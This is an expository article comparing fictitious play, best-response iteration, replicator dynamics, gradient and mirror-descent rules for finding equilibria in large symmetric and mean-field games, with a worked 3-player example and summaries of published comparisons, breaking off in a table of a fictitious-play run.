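# Fictitious play, best-response updates and payoff-gradient dynamics in large symmetric games

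## Symmetric games and the update rules being compared

Game theory studies situations in which several players each choose an action and receive a payoff that depends on everyone's choices. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Players may also choose randomly, picking each action with some probability. A game is symmetric when all players have the same actions and the same payoff function, so that a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many of the others choose each action. Rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma are small symmetric games. Larger examples include drivers choosing among routes and traders choosing among strategies in one market.

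To find an equilibrium of a symmetric game with a hundred players, analysts start from a guess, usually a probability distribution that every player follows, and apply an update rule repeatedly until no player could gain much by deviating. Some rules move the distribution, at once or gradually, towards the action with the highest current payoff. Others shift probability in proportion to differences in payoff, or use gradient descent on a measure of how much a player could gain by deviating. Analysts have found that rules of the first kind often fail to converge in large symmetric games, while the others often converge, though the pattern reverses in some games.

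### Symmetric games and opponent configurations

The formal definition of a symmetric game goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues restate it in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025). Every player has the same set of actions, and if the players swap actions, their payoffs are swapped in the same way. In a two-player game, this means that the column player's payoff table is the row player's with rows and columns exchanged. Tewolde and colleagues call such games totally symmetric to distinguish them from games that are symmetric in a looser sense. Matching Pennies is symmetric only in the looser sense. One player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the players can trade places only if one of them also relabels heads and tails. From here on, "symmetric" means totally symmetric.

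A small game from the appendix of *Data Structures for Deviation Payoffs* (Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, 2023) illustrates every definition. Three players each pick action 1, 2 or 3. A player who alone picks action a earns a. If exactly two players pick action a, each earns −a, and if all three pick the same action, each earns 0. A player earns the most, 3, by being the only one to pick action 3, and the least, −3, when exactly one other player also picks it.

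A player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many of the other P − 1 players choose each of the A actions. A list of these counts is called an opponent configuration. In the example, two opponents choose among three actions, which gives six configurations: three in which they choose the same action and three in which they choose different ones. The function v(a, c) gives the payoff to a player who picks action a against configuration c, so a 3 × 6 table of payoffs describes the whole game.

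Games with a hundred players are manageable because they have relatively few configurations. Each configuration corresponds to one way of arranging P − 1 identical opponents in a row with A − 1 dividers that separate the groups choosing each action, so there are (P + A − 2 choose P − 1) configurations. A table with a separate entry for every combination of individual choices has A^P entries. For 100 players and 3 actions, that is 3^100, about 5 × 10^47, compared with 5,050 configurations. With 6 actions there are about 92 million configurations, and Wiedenbeck and Brinkman consider it entirely reasonable to store a game of that size. In 4-action games, their best design computes payoffs for 384 players faster than a conventional lookup table does for 12. Extra actions are harder to handle, since 100 players with 10 actions would already need some 3.9 trillion configurations.

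### Mixtures, deviation payoffs and regret

A mixture σ is a probability distribution over actions that every player uses, each drawing independently. Write σ(a) for the probability of action a. The deviation payoff u(a) is the expected payoff of one player who picks a while all the others follow the mixture. Computing it means weighting each configuration by its probability:

u(a) = Σ over c of v(a, c) · R(c) · σ(1)^c(1) · σ(2)^c(2) · … · σ(A)^c(A)

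Here c(b) is the number of opponents on action b, and R(c) = (P − 1)! / (c(1)! · c(2)! · … · c(A)!) is the number of ways to assign individual opponents to actions with those counts. The probability of a configuration does not depend on the deviating player's action, so a program computes the probabilities once and uses them for all A deviation payoffs.

In the example the sum collapses. Let s be the probability of action a. Each of the two opponents picks a with probability s, so the deviator is alone on a with probability (1 − s)², meets exactly one opponent there with probability 2s(1 − s), and meets both with probability s². The deviation payoff is therefore

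u(a) = a(1 − s)² − a · 2s(1 − s) + 0 · s² = a(1 − s)(1 − 3s)

An action has a positive payoff if players use it less than a third of the time, and a negative payoff if they use it more than a third of the time but not always. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman work through the mixture (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which puts the probability of action 1 below one third and the other two above it. The formula gives payoffs of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for action 1, 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.50 for action 2 and 3 × 0.6 × (−0.2) = −0.36 for action 3.

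A player who follows the mixture earns the average of the deviation payoffs, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. Call this average ū; in the example it is 0.063 − 0.250 − 0.144 = −0.331. The gain from leaving the mixture for action a is u(a) − ū, which is 0.961 for action 1, −0.169 for action 2 and −0.029 for action 3. The regret of a mixture is the largest of these gains, here 0.961. Regret is never negative, because the best of several payoffs cannot be lower than their average, and it is zero exactly when the mixture is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. Work on mean-field games, the limit in which the number of players goes to infinity, calls this quantity exploitability.

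One of the rules below also uses deviation derivatives. The derivative ∂u(a)/∂σ(b) measures how the payoff of action a changes as the other players put a little more probability on action b. Differentiating the sum over configurations term by term gives all A × A of them. In the example, the payoff of action a depends only on its own probability s, with slope a(6s − 4). At (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) the three slopes are −3.4, −2.0 and −4.8. All are negative because crowding lowers payoffs, and action 3's payoff is the most sensitive.

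### Why an equilibrium exists and why it is usually mixed

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium that respects all of the game's symmetries. In a symmetric game, this means that some mixture is an equilibrium when every player uses it. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) spells out this special case. The 3-player example has exactly one such mixture, which puts probability one third on each action. All three deviation payoffs are then zero, so no player gains by switching. Under any other mixture, some action has probability below one third and a positive payoff, while another has probability above one third and a payoff of at most zero. A player could then gain by moving probability from the second action to the first, so the mixture is not an equilibrium.

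Everyone playing the same single action is an equilibrium only if that action is a best reply to everyone else choosing it. Many games of interest reward players for avoiding a crowd and have no such action. In chicken, two drivers head for each other, and each does best to swerve if the other goes straight and to go straight if the other swerves. With the payoffs Tewolde and colleagues use, the symmetric equilibrium puts probability 0.9 on swerving. Cheng and colleagues prove that every symmetric game with two actions has an equilibrium without randomness, but in chicken the drivers take different actions in any such equilibrium. The 3-player example has six equilibria of this kind, one for each way of assigning the players to three different actions. The players' payoffs in these are 1, 2 and 3, compared with 0 for everyone in the symmetric equilibrium. Players would prefer these equilibria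 if they could agree on who takes which action. Without such an agreement, nothing distinguishes the players, which is the usual argument for studying mixtures that all of them share.

Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an equilibrium that respects given symmetries is PPAD-complete, even with two players, which means it is as hard as finding a fixed point of a continuous map in general. The difficulty depends on the number of orbits, which are sets of actions that the symmetries can map to one another. With a fixed number of orbits, an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time, though the exponent grows with that number. In a symmetric game, each action forms a single orbit across all players, so there are at most A orbits however many players join. As with storage, the difficulty therefore comes from large A rather than large P.

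Some algorithms are guaranteed to find an equilibrium, but according to Wiedenbeck and Brinkman they are many orders of magnitude slower than simple update rules. The update rules have no such guarantee in general, so it matters how they behave.

### Six rules and one step of each

Best-response iteration is the bluntest rule. Find the action b with the highest deviation payoff and let everybody play it:

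σ ← e(b), where e(b) puts probability 1 on action b

From (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) the best action is 1, so the new mixture is (1, 0, 0). Against it the deviation payoffs are 0, 2 and 3, and everyone moves to action 3. Against (0, 0, 1) they are 1, 2 and 0, and everyone moves to action 2. Against (0, 1, 0) they are 1, 0 and 3, so everyone moves back to action 3, and play alternates between actions 3 and 2 forever. Each move would be optimal if the others stayed put, but all players make the same calculation and move together.

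Fictitious play softens the jump by averaging. It keeps a count for each action, starting from some total weight C divided according to the initial mixture, adds 1 to the count of the current best response, and divides by the new total. After t earlier steps this amounts to

σ ← σ + (e(b) − σ) / (C + t + 1)

so the mixture moves in a straight line towards one corner, by a fraction that shrinks roughly as 1/t. With C = 10 the example starts from counts of 1, 5 and 4. Action 1 receives the extra unit, and the counts 2, 5 and 4 out of 11 give (0.18, 0.45, 0.36).

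Fictitious play gets its name from George W. Brown's 1951 chapter *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play*, which presented it as a way to compute the value of two-player zero-sum games, in which one side wins what the other loses. Brown's earlier memorandum for the RAND research institute, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949), gave differential equations whose steady states solve a symmetric game, and matching difference equations for digital computers. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's 1951 procedure works for zero-sum games, describing it as each player choosing in turn the best action against the opponent's accumulated mixture.

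Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, drew attention back to the fact that Brown's two players updated alternately. Brown mentioned simultaneous updating only as a minor variant, yet almost all later work adopted it. The order can matter. Suppose two players want to match each other's action and start out mismatched. If they update simultaneously, both switch and they are still mismatched. If they alternate, the first to update switches and they match. In a symmetric game with one shared mixture, only the simultaneous version makes sense, since all P players have the same beliefs and revise them together.

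Iterated better response spreads the increase over every action that beats the average. Writing g(a) = max(0, u(a) − ū) for the positive part of the gain,

σ(a) ← (σ(a) + g(a)) / (1 + Σ over b of g(b))

In the example only action 1 has a positive gain, 0.961, so the new mixture is (1.061, 0.5, 0.4) divided by 1.961, or (0.54, 0.25, 0.20). Nash used the same map in his 1951 existence proof, before it was used as an algorithm. Any mixture puts some probability on an action that does no better than average, and that action's numerator does not grow. If the map leaves the mixture unchanged, the denominator must therefore equal 1, so all the gains are zero and the mixture is an equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous map of this kind has a fixed point, but not that applying the map repeatedly leads to one.

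Hofbauer's *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith* (2000) pairs Nash's three existence proofs with the best-response dynamics (the continuous-time counterpart of fictitious play), a smoothed version of it, and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Subtracting σ(a) from both sides of the update above gives the change in σ(a) as (g(a) − σ(a) · Σg(b)) / (1 + Σg(b)). The numerator is the right-hand side of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash equation, so iterated better response is a discrete form of that equation with a step length that depends on the size of the gains.

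Replicator dynamics comes from evolutionary biology, where σ(a) is the share of a population that behaves in way a, and shares grow with reproductive success. As an algorithm it multiplies each probability by its payoff relative to the average:

σ(a) ← σ(a) · u(a) / ū

This update requires nonnegative payoffs, so analysts first add a constant k to every payoff, which does not change anyone's incentives. The lowest payoff in the example is −3, and with k = 3 the deviation payoffs become 3.63, 2.50 and 2.64, with an average of 2.669. The update then gives (0.14, 0.47, 0.40). Written as a change, the update is σ(a) · (u(a) − ū) / (ū + k), with the payoffs on their original scale, so a larger k makes the steps smaller. Because of the factor σ(a), an action with probability zero stays at zero, so runs have to start with some probability on every action.

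Projected gradient ascent adds a multiple η of the payoff vector to the mixture and returns to the nearest valid probability distribution:

σ ← Π(σ + η · u), where Π is that return to the nearest distribution

The vector u is the gradient of one player's expected payoff with respect to its own mixture. If that player uses ρ while the others stay at σ, it expects Σ ρ(a) · u(a), and the derivative of this with respect to ρ(a) is u(a). The rule therefore moves everybody in the direction that would raise the payoff of one player acting alone. While all probabilities stay positive, the projection subtracts the unweighted mean of the payoffs, so each probability changes by η times the difference between its action's payoff and that mean. With η = 0.1, the mixture in the example moves to (0.17, 0.46, 0.37). Action 1 gains twice as much probability as it does under replicator dynamics, because its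 low starting share does not reduce the gain.

Gradient descent on gains has a different target. It treats the search as minimising one number, the sum of all positive gains,

G(σ) = Σ over a of max(0, u(a) − ū)

which is zero only at an equilibrium. Each step subtracts η times the gradient of G and projects the result back onto the probability distributions. The gradient's entry for action b is a sum over the actions a that currently beat the average:

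∂G/∂σ(b) = Σ over a with u(a) > ū of [ ∂u(a)/∂σ(b) − u(b) − Σ over d of σ(d) · ∂u(d)/∂σ(b) ]

In the example, only action 1 contributes. With the slopes −3.4, −2.0 and −4.8 from above, the gradient is (−3.69, 1.50, 2.28), and a step with η = 0.05 leads to (0.29, 0.43, 0.29).

| Rule | Setting | Mixture after one step | Regret after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) | 0.96 |
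| Best-response iteration | – | (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 |
| Fictitious play | starting weight 10 | (0.18, 0.45, 0.36) | 0.55 |
| Iterated better response | – | (0.54, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.80 |
| Replicator dynamics | payoffs raised by 3 | (0.14, 0.47, 0.40) | 0.78 |
| Projected gradient ascent | step size 0.1 | (0.17, 0.46, 0.37) | 0.60 |
| Gradient descent on gains | step size 0.05 | (0.29, 0.43, 0.29) | 0.32 |

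The regrets in the last column are not a ranking of the rules, because most of them depend on a setting that the analyst picks. With twice the step size, gradient descent on gains would reach (0.47, 0.35, 0.18), where the regret is 1.10, higher than at the start. Fictitious play with a starting weight of 1 would reach (0.55, 0.25, 0.20), almost the same point that iterated better response reached.

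### The same payoffs, used differently

Every rule in the table except gradient descent on gains uses only the deviation payoff vector, in this case (0.63, −0.50, −0.36). Gradient descent on gains also needs the A × A derivatives, which made it about ten times slower than replicator dynamics in Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's timing tests. The other five rules use the same information about the game, so they differ in how much of the vector enters the update and what sets the step length.

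The only payoff information that best-response iteration and fictitious play use is which action pays most. If action 1 had paid −0.35 instead of 0.63, just ahead of action 3, neither step would have changed. The fraction by which fictitious play moves depends on how long it has been running, not on how much there is to gain. Iterated better response does use the size of the gains, and its steps shorten as the gains shrink, but it ignores how far the below-average actions fall short. In the example, both it and fictitious play leave actions 2 and 3 in their original ratio of 5 to 4, although action 2 pays −0.50 and action 3 pays −0.36. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman describe iterated better response as behaving like a smoothed fictitious play that can curve when several actions beat the average at once, whereas fictitious play always moves straight toward a corner.

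Replicator dynamics and projected gradient ascent respond to the whole payoff vector. Both take relatively more from action 2, which has the lowest payoff, than from action 3. Gradient descent on gains cuts action 3 most because action 3's payoff recovers fastest as fewer players choose it. Moving players off it therefore raises the average payoff fastest and closes the gap between that average and action 1's payoff. Rules that use only current payoffs can't account for this effect because it depends on the payoffs' derivatives.

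Any of these rules may end at a mixture that is not an equilibrium, so Wiedenbeck and Brinkman run each rule for a fixed number of steps from many evenly spread starting mixtures. They discard every endpoint whose regret, the most a player could gain by deviating, exceeds a small tolerance ε, then merge endpoints that nearly coincide to get a list of approximate equilibria. They report that fictitious play and other best-response updates are ineffective by this test on large symmetric games.

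## What direct comparisons have found

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman state in one sentence that best-response updates are ineffective on large symmetric games, but they published little evidence for this. An appendix figure traces fictitious play and iterated better response on a single game as an example of typical performance, and in the caption they add that both rules tend to struggle to converge to mixed equilibria. They don't report success rates or how many games they tried, and they describe the starting weight C of fictitious play only as some constant. Their claim is an observation by experienced users rather than a measurement, but they released code for both rules, so others can check it.

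### Random symmetric games with many players

Wiedenbeck and Brinkman report much more about the two rules they recommend, replicator dynamics and gradient descent on gains. They tested both on randomly generated games, mostly of a kind they call additive-sine games. Such a game has 200 intermediate functions. Each function counts the players on a random subset of the actions and applies a random sine wave plus a random low-degree polynomial to the count. An action's payoff is a randomly weighted sum of the results. They also built Gaussian mixture games, in which each action's payoff is a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on random configurations. In both kinds, payoffs can rise and fall repeatedly as players change actions, so a game can have many equilibria.

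Before solving a game, they rescale its payoffs to run from almost 0 to 1,000, which makes step sizes easier to tune. Their timing tests ran 1,000 steps from each of 100 starting mixtures. For games with four actions, these tests finished in reasonable time with up to 512 players.

The main example is a Gaussian mixture game with 100 players and 3 actions. Replicator dynamics and gradient descent on gains both found the same 3 approximate equilibria. Replicator dynamics also found 2 that gradient descent missed, and gradient descent found 6 that replicator dynamics missed. Together they found 11, but neither method can rule out others.

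In one of two further games, replicator dynamics found 4 equilibria and gradient descent found 2, although several gradient runs stopped close to the other two and might have reached them with better settings. In the other game, gradient descent found 10 and replicator dynamics found 3. Gradient descent had many more failed runs, which ended at mixtures with high regret. Replicator dynamics failed less often, but its starting points divided very unevenly among the equilibria, and some equilibria attracted none of them. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman therefore advise running both rules and pooling the results. They picked these games as illustrations, so the counts don't show how often either rule finds more equilibria.

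Wiedenbeck and Brinkman also report that adding an action makes a given run of local search much less likely to end at an equilibrium, because it adds a dimension to the space of mixtures. They suggest solving a smaller game with only a few of the actions, then computing the deviation payoffs of the excluded actions against the solution. If an excluded action has a higher payoff than the solution, it replaces a weaker action and the search starts again. This finds equilibria that use few actions, if the game has any. For games too large to store as a table, they point to methods that sample payoffs, such as the gradient descent of Gemp and colleagues (2022).

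The filter may also put fictitious play at a disadvantage. Every run stops after a fixed number of steps, so a rule that approaches an equilibrium slowly fails just as one that never approaches it does. Fictitious play is likely to progress slowly because its steps are of size 1/t. In most games, the published traces are not enough to tell whether it was approaching an equilibrium slowly or not at all.

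### Small games with separate payoffs for each player

Ganzfried (2020), in *Fictitious Play Outperforms Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, reached a more favorable view of fictitious play by comparing it with a different method on different games. Several strong poker programs use counterfactual regret minimization. In a game where everybody moves once, a player using this method adds up, for each action, how much more that action would have earned than the player's own mixture in every round so far. This total is the action's cumulative regret. In the next round the player picks each action with probability proportional to its cumulative regret, leaving out actions whose total is negative. The output is the average of all the mixtures played. Like fictitious play, the method averages over the whole past, but it also uses the size of payoff differences, which fictitious play ignores.

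Ganzfried compared fictitious play with counterfactual regret minimization on 10,000 random games of each size, or 100,000 where the results were too close to separate, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These games are not symmetric, since each player has an unrelated payoff table and its own mixture. Both rules started from uniform mixtures and ran for 10,000 rounds, or 1,000 in the largest games. Neither rule has parameters to tune. The table gives the average error, where error is the most any player could gain by deviating, with fictitious play listed first.

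| Players | 3 actions | 5 actions | 10 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.012 / 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.007 / 0.008 | 0.022 / 0.023 | 0.056 / 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.020 / 0.020 | 0.046 / 0.051 | 0.067 / 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.033 / 0.035 | 0.054 / 0.066 | 0.043 / 0.064 |

Fictitious play did better or tied at every size in the table, and its lead was widest in games with four or five players and ten actions. In two-player zero-sum games, which the table leaves out, it did slightly better with 3 actions and worse with 5 and 10. Ganzfried also ran both rules on nine families of five-player games from GAMUT, a standard generator of test games. Fictitious play did better in six families and tied in three. In congestion games, where players share facilities that get worse with use, its average error was about 0.00002 on payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1.

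With three actions, the error of fictitious play grew about fortyfold between two players and five. Ganzfried acknowledges in *Fictitious Play with Maximin Initialization* (2022) that the average error becomes relatively large as games grow. But the error of counterfactual regret minimization grew just as fast, so responding only to the best action cannot be the whole reason. These results do not contradict Wiedenbeck and Brinkman, because Ganzfried tested at most five players and did not test replicator dynamics or gradient descent on gains. An average error of 0.03 to 0.07 may also be acceptable for one purpose but too large to pass a strict filter for another.

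### Crowds of infinitely many players

Researchers studying mean-field games, the limit of infinitely many players, have compared the rules more systematically. Most of their games last many time steps, and each player has a state, such as a position on a map. A policy gives a mixture of actions for every state (and often for every time step), and rewards depend on how the population spreads over the states. Finding a best response therefore requires solving a planning problem over the whole game. Fictitious play keeps a running average of best responses and the population distributions they produce. Best-response iteration is called fixed-point iteration in this literature.

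Fictitious play is usually compared with online mirror descent. At each step, online mirror descent computes what every action would earn in every state, given the current crowd and assuming that the player follows the current policy afterwards. It multiplies these payoffs by a step size η and adds them to a running total for each action in each state. The next policy picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. In a game with one state and one move, this means multiplying σ(a) by exp(η · u(a)) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This is the multiplicative weights update, which is closely related to replicator dynamics.

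In *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent*, Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2021) compared online mirror descent with two forms of fictitious play. The weight on the newest best response shrinks as α/(2 + t) in one form and stays at a constant α in the other, called damped fictitious play. Mirror descent converged faster in all their comparisons. It also needs half the memory, since it stores one running total and one distribution, while fictitious play stores the latest best response, the average policy and a distribution for each.

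| Game | States | Memory, mirror descent | Memory, fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 2,000 to 20,000 | 84 to 229 kB | 168 to 458 kB |
| Building evacuation | 8 billion | 0.21 TB | 0.42 TB |
| Crowd following a moving target | 273 billion | 5 TB | 10 TB |
| Populations chasing each other (large version) | 800 million | 73 GB | 146 GB |

The random games provide the clearest comparison. Each had 10 or 20 actions and a reward that fell with the logarithm of the number of players in the same state, and Perolat and colleagues averaged results over five games per size. Mirror descent was fastest with a well-chosen step size. Of the several they tried, 0.1 worked every time, while 1 could make it unstable. Larger games slowed both methods, but mirror descent much less.

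The evidence from the larger games is weaker. In the evacuation game, players leave a building of 20 floors, each 200 cells by 200, over 10,000 time steps. Perolat and colleagues' plot caption gives α = 0.00001 for the shrinking form of fictitious play, whereas ordinary fictitious play has α near 1. At the stated rate, the policy would have moved only about 0.01% of the way towards its best responses after a million steps. At the rate plotted for the chase game, 0.001, it would have moved about 1%. Tiny rates make sense for mirror descent, because its rate multiplies payoffs summed over thousands of time steps, but in fictitious play the rate is a fraction of the policy itself. Either the captions are wrong or these plots show a version of fictitious play that barely moved. For the moving-target game, Perolat and colleagues compared the two methods only on a smaller version. The chase game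 has several populations with different goals, so it isn't symmetric in the sense used here.

### A proved rate for fictitious play

The same paper's theoretical results favour fictitious play. Perolat and colleagues prove that the regret of fictitious play falls at least as fast as 1/t whenever crowding lowers payoffs, extending a proof by Perrin and colleagues to several populations. Their theorem covers a continuous-time version, in which the mixture moves smoothly towards the current best response instead of in steps.

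The argument is short in a game with one state and one move. With b again the best action against σ, the regret is φ = (e(b) − σ) · u, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. In continuous time, fictitious play moves the mixture at the rate

dσ/dt = (e(b) − σ) / t

Both the payoffs and the mixture change as time passes, so

dφ/dt = (e(b) − σ) · du/dt − dσ/dt · u

A change in which action is best adds nothing, because the old and new best actions pay the same at the moment of the switch. By the rule of motion, e(b) − σ equals t · dσ/dt. Substituting this into both terms gives

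dφ/dt = t · (dσ/dt · du/dt) − φ/t

The product dσ/dt · du/dt measures whether the actions gaining probability are also gaining payoff. If payoffs penalise crowding, those actions lose payoff on balance, so the product is zero or negative. This leaves dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t, so φ(t) is at most φ(1)/t.

The payoff condition, called monotonicity, requires that for any two distributions σ and τ, the sum over actions of (σ(a) − τ(a)) · (u(a) at σ − u(a) at τ) is never positive. The algebra also works with finitely many players. It covers the 3-player example from the first section, where an action's payoff falls as its probability s rises, up to s = 2/3. The best action in that example always has probability below one third, so fictitious play never pushes any action's probability above 2/3. From a start at (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), continuous fictitious play converges to the equilibrium at a rate of at least 1/t,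 but best-response iteration never settles.

For online mirror descent, Perolat and colleagues prove convergence in continuous time under a slightly stricter version of the condition. They show that a measure of distance between the current policy and the equilibrium keeps shrinking, but leave the rate of convergence as an open question. So fictitious play had the stronger guarantee, but mirror descent gave better results, at least in games where crowding lowers payoffs.

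### Mean-field comparisons since 2024

Fictitious play is still a standard baseline. *Last-iterate Convergence in Regularized Graphon Mean Field Game* (2024) uses it as the baseline in experiments on games whose players interact through a network, because of its reputation for robust approximations. The paper also notes that fictitious play takes a lot of computation, since every iteration needs a complete best response.

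Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, repeated the comparison with ordinary fictitious play. In their main game, players cross a concert hall of 15 by 15 cells. The players are drawn towards two points at the front and face a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the crowd in their cell. Guo and Laurière ran seven kinds of rule for 1,000 updates each, with the same fixed settings throughout. They ran mirror descent with two step sizes, 0.1 and 0.01.

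With a mild crowd penalty, mirror descent at step size 0.1 ended with the lowest regret, about 0.008. Its regret was 0.0008 when players' moves had a random component, which spreads the crowd out. Best-response iteration kept oscillating at high regret. In a small maze, mirror descent at the same step size again had the lowest regret, 0.045 without random moves and 0.0001 with them.

Guo and Laurière then made the crowd penalty ten times as strong and changed nothing else. Mirror descent at step size 0.1 now ended with high regret whether or not moves were random. Without random moves, a softened fictitious play that spreads some probability over near-best actions had the lowest regret, 0.53, slightly below the 0.66 of mirror descent at step size 0.01. With random moves, ordinary fictitious play had clearly the lowest regret, 0.17, compared with 0.46 for its softened form and 0.48 for mirror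 descent at step size 0.01.

The reversal fits how the rules use payoffs. A tenfold penalty makes mirror descent react about ten times as strongly to the same change in the crowd, so a step size that worked well before becomes far too large. Fictitious play takes steps of the same length whatever the scale of payoffs. Guo and Laurière tried only two step sizes for mirror descent, and one between or below them might have done better. But an analyst does not know the right step size for a new game in advance, and fictitious play doesn't require choosing one.

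The strongest evidence against a general preference for mirror descent comes from *Bench-MFG*, in which Magnino, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested eight rules on steady-state games, where the population settles into a distribution that no longer changes. For a set of handmade games, they searched over each rule's settings and kept those with the lowest final regret, averaged over four runs. Mirror descent often reached low regret on these games, particularly in a version of rock-paper-scissors, but it was very sensitive to its settings. Fictitious play converged even in games that violate monotonicity, where no theorem guarantees convergence.

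They also generated random games in which the crowd affects both rewards and movement, each either additively (A) or multiplicatively (M). Mirror descent was among the weakest methods on these games. The table shows average final regret over ten games of each type. The first letter of each type describes the crowd's effect on movement and the second its effect on rewards. Particle swarm is a search method that keeps many candidate policies and moves them towards those with the lowest regret found so far.

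| Rule | 5 states, 5 actions (A/M) | 5 states, 5 actions (M/M) | 25 states, 10 actions (A/A) | 25 states, 10 actions (M/A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-response iteration | 1.65 | 0.073 | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| Fictitious play | 0.62 | 0.012 | 0.0026 | 0.0003 |
| Online mirror descent | 2.31 | 1.01 | 1.44 | 1.47 |
| Particle swarm | 0.23 | 0.18 | 3.86 | 4.02 |

Fictitious play beat mirror descent in all four columns, by a factor of several hundred or more in the larger games. In the first column, the spread between games was larger than the averages, so a few hard games probably account for most of the difference. Magnino and colleagues published their searches over settings only for the handmade games. Mirror descent is sensitive to its settings, so poor choices may explain part of its weaker results on the random games.

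Even plain best-response iteration did well on the larger random games. It always ends with a policy that picks a single action in each state, so its regret can be close to zero only if some such policy is nearly an equilibrium. These random games therefore had equilibria with hardly any mixing, which a rule that jumps to the best action can reach directly. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's criticism concerned mixed equilibria. Mirror descent is at a disadvantage in these games because it gives every action some probability and needs time to push the probabilities of bad actions towards zero.

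The usual convergence guarantee for best-response iteration doesn't cover many interesting games either. It requires the map from one crowd to the next to be a contraction, meaning that each step brings any two crowds closer together. Magnino and colleagues prove that if the best response is unique for every crowd and varies continuously with it, then it must be the same for every crowd, even if the crowd affects payoffs. A unique best response picks one action per state, and there are only finitely many such policies, so it cannot change continuously from one to another.

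The best-response rules still worked well on these random games at a larger scale. With 400 states and six actions, fictitious play and best-response iteration kept average regret below 0.001 when the crowd affected movement multiplicatively and rewards additively, and below 0.02 when it affected movement additively and rewards multiplicatively. In the first setting, fictitious play took 274 seconds, particle swarm took 432 and the other rules took 173 to 181. Particle swarm ended with a regret of about 5.3.

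Neither fictitious play nor mirror descent performed best in an epidemic game. Healthy players in this game choose between staying in and going out, and the risk of infection outdoors rises with the share of the population already infected. The crowd therefore affects the odds of moving between states, which the monotonicity theorems do not allow for. Guo and Laurière compared both rules, each with several settings, with methods that combine the equilibrium conditions into one function and minimise it by gradient steps, which resembles gradient descent on gains but uses a different function. They gave all methods roughly equal running time. Adam, a widely used optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable, was the fastest. With 50 time steps, only Adam cut regret below a hundredth of its starting value; with 100, two other gradient methods on the same function did too.

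Under smoothness conditions, projected gradient descent on such a function is guaranteed to drive regret to zero only if it takes small enough steps and starts close enough to an equilibrium. In a game with at least three equilibria, Guo and Laurière ran NAdam, a variant of Adam, from 20 random starts around each of three target equilibria. Almost all runs reached some equilibrium, but only 65% to 75% of the closest starts and 25% to 45% of the most distant ones ended at the target. As in Wiedenbeck and Brinkman's games, an analyst who wants to find more than one equilibrium has to start from many places.

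## What is lost by responding only to the best action

Best-response rules did well on the random mean-field games whose equilibria involve hardly any mixing, but Wiedenbeck and Brinkman saw them struggle on games with mixed equilibria. Part of the reason is that these rules use only the identity of the best action. That is enough if everyone plays one action in equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions in use have the same payoff, and knowing the best action gives almost no information about the probabilities that make those payoffs equal.

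### A tiny change in the mixture flips the response

In the 3-player example, every action pays zero at the uniform mixture. Moving a probability of 0.001 from action 1 to action 2 makes action 1 the best response, with a payoff of about 0.002. Moving it from action 2 to action 3 instead makes action 2 best, and moving it from action 3 to action 1 makes action 3 best. The best action's payoff is at most 0.006, in a game whose payoffs run from −3 to 3. Yet the best response jumps between corners of the simplex, the triangle of all mixtures, whose corners are the single actions. The jump is just as large when there is almost nothing to gain as when there is a lot.

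Best-response iteration therefore cannot stay at a mixed equilibrium. Even if it starts there, it has to break the tie and move everyone to a single action. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a minimal example. A large crowd chooses between left and right, and each person incurs a penalty proportional to the number on the same side. An even split is the only equilibrium, but from any other start the whole crowd goes to the emptier side, then to the other, and so on forever.

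Magnino and colleagues' contraction result assumes a unique best response that varies continuously with the crowd. Cui and Koeppl need neither assumption. They show that if a rule always picks its response from a finite list, however it breaks ties, the map from one crowd to the next is either constant or can magnify small differences between crowds by an unbounded factor, in which case it cannot be a contraction. They point out that the iteration could still converge for some other reason, but according to the survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022), pure best-response iteration rarely converges in practice without some smoothing, even in games with helpful structure.

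Ties can also stall a rule. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, ran rock-paper-scissors with a version of fictitious play that picks the most profitable step length each time. From rock, the first step led to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors are equally good replies. If the tie goes to paper, the best step length is zero and the rule stops moving. Their run continued only because rounding errors of a few billionths broke the tie in favor of scissors.

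### Why fictitious play keeps stepping off the equilibrium

Fictitious play dampens these jumps by taking smaller and smaller steps, but each step still moves toward a single pure strategy, even when the mixture is already at the equilibrium.

Let σ be the current mixture, e(b) the mixture that puts all its weight on the best action b, and N the starting weight plus the number of steps so far. Each probability in σ is a count divided by N, and each step of fictitious play adds 1 to the count for b. Successive mixtures are therefore |e(b) − σ| / (N + 1) apart, so at least one of them is half that distance or more from the equilibrium. Near a mixed equilibrium of any game, |e(b) − σ| does not shrink to zero, so the error cannot stay below order 1/N.

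The 3-player example shows this. The table continues the run that starts with counts of 1, 5 and 4, and ties go to the lowest-numbered action.

| Step | Action added | Counts | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1, 5, 4 | 0.961 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 5, 4 | 0.548 |
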